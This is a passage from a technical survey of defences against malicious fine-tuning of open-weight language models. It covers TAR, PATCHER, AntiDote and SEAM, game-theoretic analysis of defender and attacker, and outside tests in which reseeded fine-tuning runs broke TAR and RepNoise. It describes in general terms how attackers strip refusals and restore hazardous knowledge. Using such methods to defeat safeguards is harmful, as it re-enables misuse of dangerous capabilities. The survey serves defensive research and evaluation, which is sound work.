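| 97% on one wrong word, 1% on each other word | 4.61 | 0.17 |
| 25% on every word | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A defender who maximizes cross-entropy prefers the confidently wrong model in the first row, while one who maximizes entropy prefers the model in the second row, whose prediction contains no information. A confident error, like the swapped labels in MLAC, may still contain information that the attacker can use.

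Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so a huge loss early in the attack could outweigh low losses later. That can't fully explain the result, because *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* capped the cross-entropy in its comparison and the early spike still appeared. The first-order update suggests another reason. If the defender's loss is the attacker's loss with its sign reversed, the defender's gradient at each attacked point is roughly the reverse of the attacker's next step. Applying that gradient to the released weights moves them back along the attacker's path, which the attacker can then retrace. The entropy gradient points in a different direction. MLAC had less of this problem because it differentiated through the attack. This reasoning is inferred from the form of the update, and the published evidence is the shape of the loss curves.

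The effect lasted longer than the simulated attacks. In one test attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss stopped falling after about 200 steps and never went below 7. Guessing uniformly among Llama-3's 128,256 word fragments gives a loss of 11.76. A loss of 7 means the model typically assigned the correct fragment a probability of about 0.1%, which is over 100 times better than guessing but useless for writing text. When a standard unlearning method protected the model instead, the same attack needed fewer than 20 steps to reach the loss at which the knowledge returns.

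### Results on dangerous knowledge

The main test used 26 attackers for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other subjects. The attackers differed in data, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and type of fine-tuning, and each ran for 500 steps. General accuracy is the score on a broad knowledge test, excluding the questions closest to the restricted subject.

| Subject | General accuracy, undefended | General accuracy, TAR | Restricted subject, undefended | Restricted subject, TAR before attack | Restricted subject, TAR after attack |
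|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% | 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% | 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% | 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP questions reduced biosecurity accuracy to 31.2%, but the attacks raised it again to an average of 64.9%. With TAR, accuracy after the attacks averaged 35.2%. Guessing would score 25%, and attackers recovered about 22% of the undefended model's margin above that level with TAR, compared with about 88% with the unlearning method.

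MLAC scaled less well than TAR. When TAR's developers adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B, training diverged until they capped the loss. The resulting model had a general accuracy of 49.1% and a post-attack biosecurity accuracy of 50.6%. TAR did better on both measures.

The post-attack figures are averages, but the adversary, as the follower in the game, picks the best attack. If 24 attacks left a model at 28% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 31.2%, lower than TAR's, even though the defence had failed against those two. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports weaker resistance to some attacks, including low-rank fine-tuning.

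When TAR kept the score on restricted material low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. The attacker therefore ended up with a damaged model, which helps the defender if the attacker needs a capable one. But honest users' models could also lose their general abilities if some of the restricted material got into their training data.

Ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated subject still worked. After two passes over economics texts, the biosecurity-protected model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on restricted questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry-protected model gained 4.2 points in economics, and its score on restricted questions fell slightly.

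### What the protection costs in usefulness

TAR lowered general accuracy by an average of 10.6 points across the three subjects. The loss for biosecurity was 12.6 points, or about 30% of the model's margin over guessing. A developer would hardly accept losses this large in a commercial release, where a few points often separate competing models.

Removing one part of the method at a time shows where the loss comes from.

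| Version of the biosecurity model | General accuracy | Restricted subject before attack | Restricted subject after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5% | 47.3% | 35.5% |
| Full TAR, w = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 39.9% |
| Full TAR, w = 4 | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Random mapping alone lowered general accuracy by 7.6 points and gave little protection against fine-tuning. Training against simulated attacks alone gave almost the same post-attack score as the full method and left the model more useful. But that version scored 47.3% before any attack, so an attacker would do better to use it as released than to fine-tune it. Random mapping is therefore still necessary as an initial safeguard.

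The last two rows show that raising w from 1 to 4 lowered post-attack accuracy by 4.7 points and general accuracy by 7.8, or about 1.7 points of usefulness lost for each point of protection gained. In the bilevel problem set out earlier, w = 4 is therefore the better of the two settings only if μ, the harm the defender would accept to save one unit of usefulness, is below about 0.6, with both measured in points of accuracy. For a developer who places more value on usefulness, w = 1 is better, since it recovers most of the general accuracy and still keeps post-attack accuracy more than 20 points below that of random mapping alone.

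### Weaker results for refusals

For refusals, TAR uses a different tamper-resistance loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), which is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same harmful request. The simulated attacker fine-tunes on harmful answers for 64 steps, and the defender then trains the released weights so that the attacked model still favours refusal. This version had only 100 outer steps.

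Five test attacks fine-tuned the models for ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests. The average attack success rate afterwards was 63.9% for TAR and 72.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Three other defences had higher rates, between 74.5% and 84.8%, though two of them used different base models. TAR's score for conversational ability fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Before any fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against the original. A developer using TAR would therefore reduce the success rate after a fine-tuning attack by 8.6 points but make the model easier to misuse as released.

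Training went well by its own measure, and by the end the model preferred the refusal to the harmful answer in almost every training pair, at every step of the simulated attacks. But this is a much weaker property than refusing every new request, and the test attacks also used different data and ran longer than the simulated ones. Refusal training leaves harmful knowledge in the model, so an attacker has less to rebuild than after the random mapping. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, add that TAR's refusal objective does not necessarily flatten the harmful loss, which its entropy objective is designed to do.

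### 48,000 steps to resist 500

Training the biosecurity model took 48,000 simulated attack steps, about 96 times the 500 steps of a typical test attack, which usually used the same batch size. That count excludes the computation of the tamper-resistance and retain losses. A developer with enough compute to pretrain a model can do this once, but the ratio matters when attacks get longer. If every simulated attack were as long as the real one, TAR's 750 outer steps would require 750 times as many simulated steps as the real attack, or 375,000 for a 500-step attack.

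Longer simulations seem to help. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* tests runs of 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps against a 1,000-step attack. With each increase, the attacker's loss was higher and stayed high for longer.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) therefore tries to get more use out of each simulated attack. Its method, PATCHER, runs an attack of 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. The defender then makes 1,000 updates to reduce

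½ × (safe-answer loss at θ + δ) + ½ × (safe-answer loss at θ)

and only after that simulates a new attack. Fifteen rounds take 4,500 attack steps and 15,000 defence updates, or 0.3 attack steps per update, compared with 64 for TAR.

PATCHER makes the same approximation as TAR's first-order update, treating the attack as a constant shift, and keeps using the shift after the weights have moved. The paper bounds the resulting error, relative to the size of the true gradient. For T real attack steps and S simulated ones, with S no larger than T, the bound is roughly

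error ≤ η × [L₁ × T + L₂ × G × (T − S)]

L₁ and L₂ are the largest curvatures of the harmful loss and the safe-answer loss, and G limits how much steeper the harmful loss can be than the safe one. Simulating more steps shrinks the second term, but the first remains even when S equals T. If the error is below 1, a small enough update is guaranteed to help, but with ηL₁ = 0.001 and a 2,000-step attack, the first term alone is 2. The bound therefore explains why longer simulations should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the defence works. Reusing δ for k updates adds an error proportional to η²Tk, which is small when η is small.

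The experiments attacked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, by training it for 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest school mathematics. On one set of harmful prompts, attacks succeeded 18.2% of the time against PATCHER and 56.0% against a model with ordinary safety training. When the harmful examples came from a dataset unlike the simulated attacker's, the rates were 71.4% and 76.1%, so PATCHER lost most of its benefit on those prompts. The defence also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew.

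Simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that, possibly because a long simulated run strays further from the path a real attacker takes. Reusing each simulated attack for 200 updates instead of 1,000 lowered the attack success rate from 18.2% to 8.8% but required simulating more attacks. Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

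### Learning the attacker

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, by how each one represents the future attacker. Many simulate a very short attack. CTRAP, for example, simulates one step of harmful training and trains the resulting model to output a fixed error message in ordinary conversation, so that harmful training should ruin the model.

Another way to avoid long simulations is to train a second network to produce attacks directly. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) uses a network that reads the language model's internal activations on a harmful request and outputs a low-rank patch, a small change to the weights of the kind LoRA learns. The two networks take turns training. The attacking network trains to make the patched model prefer harmful answers, then its weights stay fixed while the language model trains to prefer refusals with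 the patch in place. To keep the model useful, the defender also trains it on ordinary tasks with the patch removed.

In game terms, the network is a learned approximation of the attacker's best response. Producing a patch takes one pass through the network instead of dozens of training steps, and the defender can differentiate through that pass exactly. However, the defender is then trained against patches, whereas real attackers use fine-tuning. Patches are more powerful than fine-tuning in that the network can generate a new one for every request, while a fine-tuned model uses the same weights for all of them. They are also more limited, because they make only low-rank changes, while full fine-tuning can change every weight freely.

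Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights, fine-tuning each on data that was 20% harmful. After this attack, the largest model, Gemma-3-27B, gave harmful answers 9.8% of the time with the defence, compared with 44.2% with ordinary safety training. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was slightly higher with the defence, at 95.3% against 94.1%. This is a much better trade-off than TAR's, though the attack was milder than training on harmful data alone.

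It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the learned attacker. Booster, which simulates just one harmful step, scored 13.5% on Gemma-3-27B. On the 12-billion-weight version, it scored 9.5% and AntiDote scored 9.4%. Booster did slightly better than AntiDote on Aya Expanse 8B. Booster and TAR were also marginally better against some prompts that bury a harmful request among harmless ones. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that the model's activations look normal on these prompts, so a defence trained on suspicious activations misses the harmful request.

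### Making the attack destroy the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) drops the simulated run. Its method, SEAM, lets an attacker make progress on harmful data but makes that progress damage the model's general ability. This reduces the usefulness term in the attacker's payoff, as described in *Decoy Direction Optimization*.

SEAM compares two gradients at the released weights, one for the loss on harmful examples and one for the loss on ordinary examples. The defender trains the model to make their cosine similarity negative. This number is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For a small attack step of size η, the ordinary loss changes by about

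−η × (length of harmful gradient) × (length of ordinary gradient) × cosine

If both gradients have length 1 and the cosine between them is −0.5, every drop of 1 in the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss by 0.5. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker has to reduce it by more. If the attacker needs a harmful loss of 2, starting from 4 would add 1 to the ordinary loss and starting from 8 would add 3, provided the cosine stays the same throughout. A third part of SEAM's loss trains refusals, and without it the model performed close to chance before any attack.

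Optimizing the cosine requires second derivatives. Like Fallah and colleagues, Wang and colleagues estimate them from differences between gradients at nearby points. Their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to ε, the distance between the points, but rounding errors grow when ε is tiny. They found that an ε of 0.001 worked, while 0.000001 was too small and 0.01 was too large. The coupling term roughly tripled the training time.

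On Llama-2-7B, SEAM barely affected the released model, whose average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%. Wang and colleagues then attacked it with 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps at five learning rates. In the version shown here, the defender had trained on seven categories of harmful content and the attacker used the other seven. The harmfulness score is a classifier's average output, from 0 to 100.

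| Learning rate of the attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general score | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
| Second | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| Third | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| Fourth | 79.6 | 48.8% | 0.0 | 33.7% |
| Highest | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The strong attacks made the model collapse, as intended. The weakest attack, in the first row, is the biggest problem for SEAM because it narrowly meets Wang and colleagues' criterion for a compromised model, which is harmfulness above 10 with a general score above 30%. When they removed the coupling term, attacks no longer lowered the general score, so the collapse comes from the opposed gradients.

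The coupling is complete only if the cosine is −1. Otherwise part of the harmful gradient is at right angles to the ordinary one, and moving along that part lowers the harmful loss without affecting the ordinary loss. The share of progress available this way is 1 − cosine², which is 75% for a cosine of −0.5 and 19% for −0.9. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM withstood attacks that mixed in ordinary data or added a term to protect general ability. With 20% harmful data, harmfulness was 9.5 with SEAM and 76.6 without it, and the general score stayed at 50.8%. They leave open how well SEAM would withstand attacks designed to learn one harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities.

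*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also shapes the loss around the released weights by adding terms for flat regions and condition numbers to a standard unlearning method. On Zephyr-7B, relearning from 60 samples raised biosecurity accuracy to 63% with the unlearning method alone and to 36% with the extra terms. TAR's result was similar, at 35.2%, but its test attacks were much larger, typically processing 64 samples in each of 500 steps.

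## What does theory say when the real attacker differs from the simulated one?

Most of the defences described so far are designed for an attacker that the developer simulated. TAR's biosecurity model, for example, was trained against 64-step runs of full fine-tuning with one optimizer and two learning rates. The person who downloads the model can differ from the simulated attacker in four ways. They may have another goal, such as a cyberattack instead of a biological weapon. They may use another method, such as a learning rate that the developer never simulated. They may have a larger budget and train for 5,000 steps. Or they may choose an attack that is not the best one for their own purposes.

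### When the attacker's mistakes are harmless

Suppose the attacker wants only to cause harm, and the defender has correctly worked out the harm from every attack available. If five attacks on a release would cause harm of 12%, 20%, 31%, 8% and 25%, the defender can count on at most 31%. An attacker who picks any of the other four does less damage. The same is true of any release θ and any attack a in the set A of possible attacks:

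H(θ, a) ≤ max over b in A of H(θ, b)

A defender who has made the right-hand side as small as possible needs no further protection against an attacker who makes mistakes or puts in little effort. *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) proves a matching result for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. A leader who guards against every reply within ε of the follower's best one chooses the same strategy as a leader who expects perfect play. Any loss of usefulness from the safeguard does not change this, because that loss depends only on the release.

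The argument holds only if the defender's set of attacks includes the one the attacker ends up using, the defender has not underestimated how much harm that attack does, and the attacker wants only to cause harm. Any of these conditions can fail when the defender relies on a simulated attacker.

### An attack missing from the set

MLAC trains the simulated attacker's learning rate because, if that rate were fixed, the defence might learn a high curvature that stops only attackers using that rate. For the single weight with a quadratic loss, suppose a defender who expects η = 0.1 sets the curvature L to 30. Each simulated step then multiplies the attacker's displacement from its optimum by 1 − ηL = −2, so after ten steps the simulated attacker is 1,024 times as far from the optimum as at the start. A longer simulation would make the defence look even better, but an attacker who uses η = 1/30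 reaches the optimum in one step.

Simulating more learning rates does not solve the problem. If the smallest simulated rate is 0.01, a curvature of 250 makes every simulated attack diverge, but an attacker with η = 0.004 again needs only one step. Once the set includes every positive learning rate, the attacker's best reply always reaches the optimum in one step, so curvature gives no protection on a single weight. The attacker doesn't need to know L either. If L is 250 and they start at a rate of 0.1, halving it after each failure, the fifth attempt converges. Doubling the curvature adds one attempt. With many weights, however, a low learning rate slows the attacker's progress in the flatter directions.

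*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reports such a gap in an earlier version of TAR. None of the simulated attackers combined harmless text with biology text in one run, and two test attacks that did so raised accuracy on the restricted questions to an average of 58.7%. After the developers added a 64-step attack of this type to the simulation, the average fell to 29.7%.

Average accuracy across all 26 test attacks also fell, from 44.9% to 35.2%. The two mixed attacks account for only about 2.2 of those 9.7 points, so accuracy after the other 24 fell by about 8 points on average. Adding one attack to the simulation can therefore help against others that the defender left out, though the theory does not guarantee this.

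### A longer attack

A guarantee against attacks of up to 64 steps doesn't cover longer ones, such as an attack of 5,000 steps. To extend it, the defender needs a limit on how fast harm can grow. Suppose the worst 64-step attack causes harm of 5%, and each further step can add at most 0.1 percentage points. After 500 steps, the harm is at most 48.6%. After 1,014 steps, the limit reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules out any level of harm.

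Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, prove a similar result about distance instead of time. Suppose a defender requires post-attack accuracy to stay below 30%, and the simulated attack ends at 27%. If accuracy changes by at most 0.5 points per unit of distance between two settings of the weights, every attack that ends less than six units from the simulated one also keeps accuracy below 30%. A defender can only use this result with a proven bound on how fast accuracy changes, and in a large network that bound might be too large to be useful.

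### One success in 26 attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* defines TAR's training objective as the expected loss over attacks drawn at random from the simulated set. TAR's reported test results are also averages. But a real attacker chooses an attack and can keep trying until one works.

Suppose that 25 of 26 attacks always fail and one always succeeds. The average success rate is 1/26, or 3.8%, but an attacker who knows which attack works will succeed every time. An attacker who doesn't know can try them in random order and will need 13.5 attempts on average. At 500 steps each, that is 6,750 steps of fine-tuning, and Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps costs perhaps tens of dollars.

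Training on the average can also lead the defender to choose the wrong model. In this example the defender has two to choose from:

| Defence | Success of attacks 1 to 25 | Success of attack 26 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 0% | 100% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Even | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A defender who minimizes the average picks the patchy defence, which gives a persistent attacker everything they want.

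The average success rate puts some limit on the worst case when the list of attacks is short. No success rate can be negative, so the highest of N rates is at most N times their average. To guarantee that none of 26 attacks succeeds more than 10% of the time, a defender needs an average below about 0.4%. With 400 attacks, the average has to be below 0.025%. With a continuous range of learning rates, no positive average is low enough to guarantee this.

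For accidental damage, the average failure rate is the right measure. If companies choose among the 26 settings at random, the patchy defence fails for about one company in 26, whereas the even defence has a 10% failure rate for every company.

A defender worried about deliberate attacks could instead train against the worst simulated attack. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2021) cites a "task-robust" form of meta-learning that uses such a minimax objective. This requires more computation because the defender must run every simulated attack to find the worst one. With six attackers, TAR's 48,000 simulated steps would become 288,000. The training would still cover only those six attackers, and the updates could alternate between two equally harmful attacks, as in the earlier example where the follower had two best replies.

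### Uncertainty about who is attacking

In a Bayesian game, the leader knows only how likely each type of follower is, and each type has its own payoffs. The earlier case of ten types with five actions each is an example. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact algorithm for finding the best odds for the leader to commit to. It avoids listing every combination of replies, so for those ten types it solves one program with 50 yes-or-no variables instead of about 9.8 million linear programs. Los Angeles International Airport began using the algorithm in 2007 to schedule its security staff.

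The Bayesian leader also minimizes an average, but a different one from TAR's:

Bayesian: sum over types of (probability of the type) × H(θ, the best attack for that type)

TAR: sum over attacks of (probability of the attack) × H(θ, the attack)

In the Bayesian game, only the attacker's goal is random, and each type of attacker still picks the attack that best serves its goal. TAR's objective also treats the choice of method as random, so it understates the danger from an attacker who compares methods and uses the most effective one.

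Suppose 90% of attackers want biological knowledge and 10% want help with hacking. One release limits harm to 10% in biology but leaves it at 80% in hacking, and another limits both to 20%. The first has lower average harm, 17% against 20%, but only while hackers make up less than one in seven attackers. A developer about to publish a new model may not be able to estimate that share so precisely.

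Averaging over attacker types makes sense when each attacker can do only limited damage, because the average then determines the expected total. Rare types matter much more if a single success could be catastrophic. For example, if 1% of attackers have a method that works, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attackers has it is over 99%. That attacker can then publish the retrained weights, so others can use them without finding the method themselves.

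### A changed mix of attacks

There is a general bound on how much the average can change when the real mix of attacks differs from the simulated one. Let P be the probabilities with which the defender simulates each attack and Q the probabilities with which real attackers use them. If harm lies between 0 and 1, then

average harm under Q ≤ average harm under P + TV(P, Q)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any group of attacks. It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they share no attacks. If the defender simulates two learning rates equally often and real attackers use them 60% and 40% of the time, the distance is 0.1, so average harm is at most 10 points higher than in the simulation. The bound holds for any model, however complicated its loss.

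Fallah and colleagues prove a related bound in their 2021 paper for a change in the training data. They consider a model that takes one small training step on a new task, whose data come from a different distribution than the tasks it prepared for. With a single earlier task, their bound becomes

|loss on the new task − loss on the earlier task| ≤ (M + 6αG²) × TV

Both losses are averages measured after the training step. M is the largest possible loss, G is the steepest possible slope, and α is the learning rate. The distance is now the one between the two data distributions. With M = 1, αG² = 0.05 and a distance of 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 0.13. The bound holds for any starting weights and does not grow with the number of examples used in the step.

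Their theorem assumes a strongly convex loss and only one training step, so it doesn't apply to a long attack on a language model. They also study how well a model prepared on a finite sample handles new data from the same tasks. Their technique for this works mainly for convex losses, since non-convex losses require a learning rate too small to be practical.

Neither bound limits the worst case, because the attacker chooses Q after seeing the weights. In the example with 26 attacks, if the attacker always uses the successful one, the distance between the attacker's mix and the defender's is 25/26. The bound on average harm is then 1/26 + 25/26 = 1, which is true but useless. The distance is 1 for any attack the defender never simulated, even one almost identical to a simulated attack. By this measure, a learning rate of 0.1001 is as far from 0.1 as a completely different method is.

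Fallah and colleagues point out that the trainer can tighten their bound by giving more weight to the earlier tasks that most resemble the expected new task. This makes sense when the new task doesn't depend on the trainer's choice of weights, but an attacker may respond by choosing the kind of task the defender weighted least.

### When the attacker also wants something else

If the players' payoffs are not directly opposed, a follower's mistake can hurt the leader. In the earlier game, mixing Top and Bottom evenly gives the leader 3.5 if the follower breaks the tie by playing Right, but 1.5 otherwise.

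A leader who wants to be safe against any reply within 0.2 of the follower's best can raise p, the probability of Bottom, to 0.6. Right then gives the follower 0.6 and Left gives 0.4, so the follower loses 0.2 by playing Left. The leader gets 3.4, giving up 0.1 for this protection, whereas keeping the even mixture risks losing 2.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study this kind of caution in general. Their leader maximizes the worst payoff over all replies that cost the follower less than δ compared with the best reply. The words "less than" matter, because with them a best commitment always exists. If the leader also had to guard against replies that cost exactly δ, the game here would have no best commitment, for the same reason as in the weak equilibrium. With Gan and colleagues' definition, the leader's best commitments are:

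| Tolerated mistake δ | Probability of Bottom | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| more than 1 | 0 | 2 |

The payoff drops suddenly in the last row because no mixture makes Left worse than Right for the follower by more than 1. The leader therefore has to allow for the follower playing Left, and switches to Top.

Gan and colleagues prove that the guaranteed payoff never rises as δ grows. It stays between the strong equilibrium payoff and the maximin payoff, which is what the leader can secure against any reply (2 here). They also prove that if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is below Δ, the leader loses at most δ/Δ compared with the strong equilibrium. Δ is the largest margin such that, for each of the follower's actions, the leader has a strategy that makes that action the best reply by at least that margin.

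In this example Δ is 1, so a δ of 0.2 can reduce the leader's payoff by at most 0.2 on that scale. The leader's payoffs range from 1 to 4, so this bound is 0.6 in the table's units, well above the actual loss of 0.1. The proof mixes the original commitment with the one that makes the desired reply most attractive, in proportions 1 − δ/Δ and δ/Δ. This gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, the mixture in the first row.

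A leader cannot always replace the robust strategy with one of the two extremes, the strong equilibrium strategy or the maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues construct a game, again with payoffs between 0 and 1, in which each extreme gives the leader at least 0.25 less than the robust strategy does.

This approach also covers small errors about what the attacker wants. If the defender's estimate of each of the attacker's payoffs is off by at most e, the attacker's truly best attack has an estimated payoff within 2e of the highest estimate. In the earlier example, the mild attack was worth 0.55 to the attacker and the harsh one 0.35, so the defender can still expect the mild attack if each estimate is off by less than 0.1. If the attacker cares much less than expected about keeping the model useful, with λ equal to 0.2 instead of 0.5, the harsh attack becomes worth 0.65 and the attacker chooses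 it. Harmful requests then succeed 90% of the time instead of 60%.

A developer who publishes weights can't commit to choosing among releases with fixed probabilities, so the mixtures are only an illustration. But the margin, meaning how much the attacker would lose by switching from the predicted attack to a more harmful one, also matters for a single release. If two releases have similar expected harm, the one with the larger margin is safer.

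*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) extends this caution to games with several followers, where the followers' equilibria can be very sensitive to the leader's actions. It also allows for a leader whose strategy is only approximately optimal, which describes any defender who stops training after a fixed number of updates.

### Modelling the mistakes

The leader can estimate how likely each of the follower's mistakes is instead of guarding against the worst one. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses a common model called quantal response. The follower chooses at random, but the probability of each action grows exponentially with its payoff to the follower. A rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the follower favours better actions. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the follower approaches perfect play.

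With β = 10, a leader who plays the even mixture in the game above expects only 2.5, because the follower picks each column half the time. At p = 0.6, the follower plays Right 88% of the time and the leader expects 3.16. The best choice is p = 0.68, which gives 3.27. This leader plays Bottom more often than one who guards only against mistakes of up to 0.2, because the follower sometimes makes larger ones. The best p depends on β, though. Gan and colleagues say an advantage of worst-case analysis is that the leader needs to know much less about the follower.

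Pita and colleagues tested several strategies on human followers, with 218 people playing 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, and each player tried to steal treasure from behind an unguarded one. The pirates earned significantly more with a strategy that allowed for imperfect replies than with the theoretically optimal one. The more successful strategy also allowed for people's tendency to assume that every possibility is equally likely when they have seen little of the leader's strategy. Allowing for that bias has no obvious use against someone who holds the weights and can inspect them indefinitely. An attacker can also automate the search over learning rates and datasets, so data on human errors may be of little use in predicting how well attackers choose.

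### Near-optimal training runs

Even an attacker who wants only harm may not be playing a zero-sum game, because fine-tuning minimizes a training loss, which is only a proxy for harm. Two runs can reach nearly the same loss on biology texts but produce models that differ in how well they answer dangerous questions, so a defender who has simulated only one of those runs has not accounted for the other.

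Besançon and colleagues handle this type of problem by requiring the leader's constraints to hold for every reply within δ of the follower's optimum. One of their motivations is an engineered system that settles towards a minimum but may stop before reaching it. An attacker's training run can stop early in a similar way.

In their example, the leader wants x to be as small as possible but needs the follower's choice y to be at least 1 − x/10. The follower makes y as large as possible, up to 1 + x/10. If the follower maximizes y exactly, x = 0 is enough, because y is then 1. If the follower may stop up to 0.1 short of the maximum, y could be as low as 0.9 at x = 0, so the leader has to raise x to 0.5.

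Some tolerances may be impossible to meet. If x could not exceed 0.3 in this example, the leader could allow for a shortfall of at most 0.06. Similarly, a defender who insists that accuracy stay below 30% after every near-optimal attack may find that no release meets that requirement.

### The price of robustness

Adding attacks to the set that a defender prepares for can only worsen the best result that the defender can guarantee. If A is a smaller set of attacks contained in a larger set B, the worst attack in B is at least as bad as the worst in A for every release. It follows that

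min over θ of (max over a in A of loss) ≤ min over θ of (max over a in B of loss)

where the loss is the harm plus the usefulness lost. Pita and colleagues prove the corresponding result for imperfect replies: the leader's best guaranteed reward never rises as ε grows. Once ε is more than twice the follower's largest possible payoff, the leader has to allow for every action and plays the maximin strategy.

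TAR improved after its developers added the mixed attack, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, which compares the best possible defences. TAR's training finds an imperfect defence, and the reported figures are averages over a fixed set of test attacks.

An example with three releases shows how the choice depends on the set. The scores for harm and lost usefulness are in the same units.

| Release | Usefulness lost | Loss under attack A | Loss under attack B | Loss under attack C |
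|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light safeguard | 2 | 10 | 72 | 92 |
| Medium safeguard | 8 | 20 | 28 | 98 |
| Heavy safeguard | 20 | 25 | 35 | 110 |

A defender who anticipates only attack A chooses the light safeguard and expects a loss of at most 10. Adding attack B changes the choice to the medium safeguard, with a guaranteed loss of at most 28. If attackers can use B, the earlier bound of 10 was never valid, because the light safeguard would have led to a loss of 72. If nobody ever uses B, choosing the medium safeguard has added 10 of unnecessary loss.

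Attack C does 90 units of harm whichever release the defender chooses, for instance because it runs long enough to undo any safeguard. A defender who adds C to the set goes back to the light safeguard, because no safeguard lowers the worst-case harm and the light one preserves the most usefulness. That leaves the model exposed to B, which the medium safeguard would mostly have stopped. A defender who plans for the worst case therefore has to leave out attackers whom no release could stop, as the usual threat models do when they exclude anyone able to pretrain a model.

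## How have these defences fared against attackers they did not simulate?

Most outside tests of meta-learned defences concern TAR, whose developers published the defended models for anyone to attack. The developers' own tests had already shown that protection depends heavily on which attackers are simulated. For example, simulating the mixed attack cut accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. According to *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the simulated version ran for 64 steps and began with harmless text, while the tested version ran for 500 steps and began with biology. The protection therefore carried over to a longer attack with the two kinds of text in the opposite order.

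After the developers added the mixed attack to the simulation, that attack could no longer show how TAR handles an unfamiliar attacker. Most of the other test attacks also resembled simulated ones. Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, 20 used a collection of biology text that simulated attackers also trained on, and 24 used full fine-tuning, as every simulated attacker did. Only two used a dataset that was not used in TAR's training. The simulated attackers used two learning rates, and the only other rate tested was a tenth of the lower one.

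TAR is known to be weak against low-rank fine-tuning and some learning rates, both of which differed from the attacks simulated in training. Its developers expected later work to fix these weaknesses easily, as they had already done for the mixed attack. Each weakness may be easy to fix individually, but an attacker needs only one that hasn't been fixed yet.

### The same attack, run five times

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise, without simulating an attacker. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used only the kinds of attack that each defence's developers claimed it could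 withstand, and began by rerunning the developers' own tests.

The original RepNoise test presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the learning rates, the most harmful run scored almost as high as the same attack on the undefended model. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so the developers had reported them correctly, but they had seen only one of many widely varying outcomes.

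Qi and colleagues repeated three of the 1,000-step attacks that TAR's developers had run, again with five seeds each. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the undefended model's score.

An attacker can keep the best of the five runs. Together they take 5,000 steps, as many as the longest attack that the original TAR paper claimed its defence could resist.

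Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested TAR against full and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. TAR made the model harder to tamper with than a model without safeguards, but the same attack succeeded from some initializations and failed from others.

In the game, the attacker chooses the order of the training examples, so a defence that fails for some orders performs poorly in the worst case.

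### Where TAR's resistance came from

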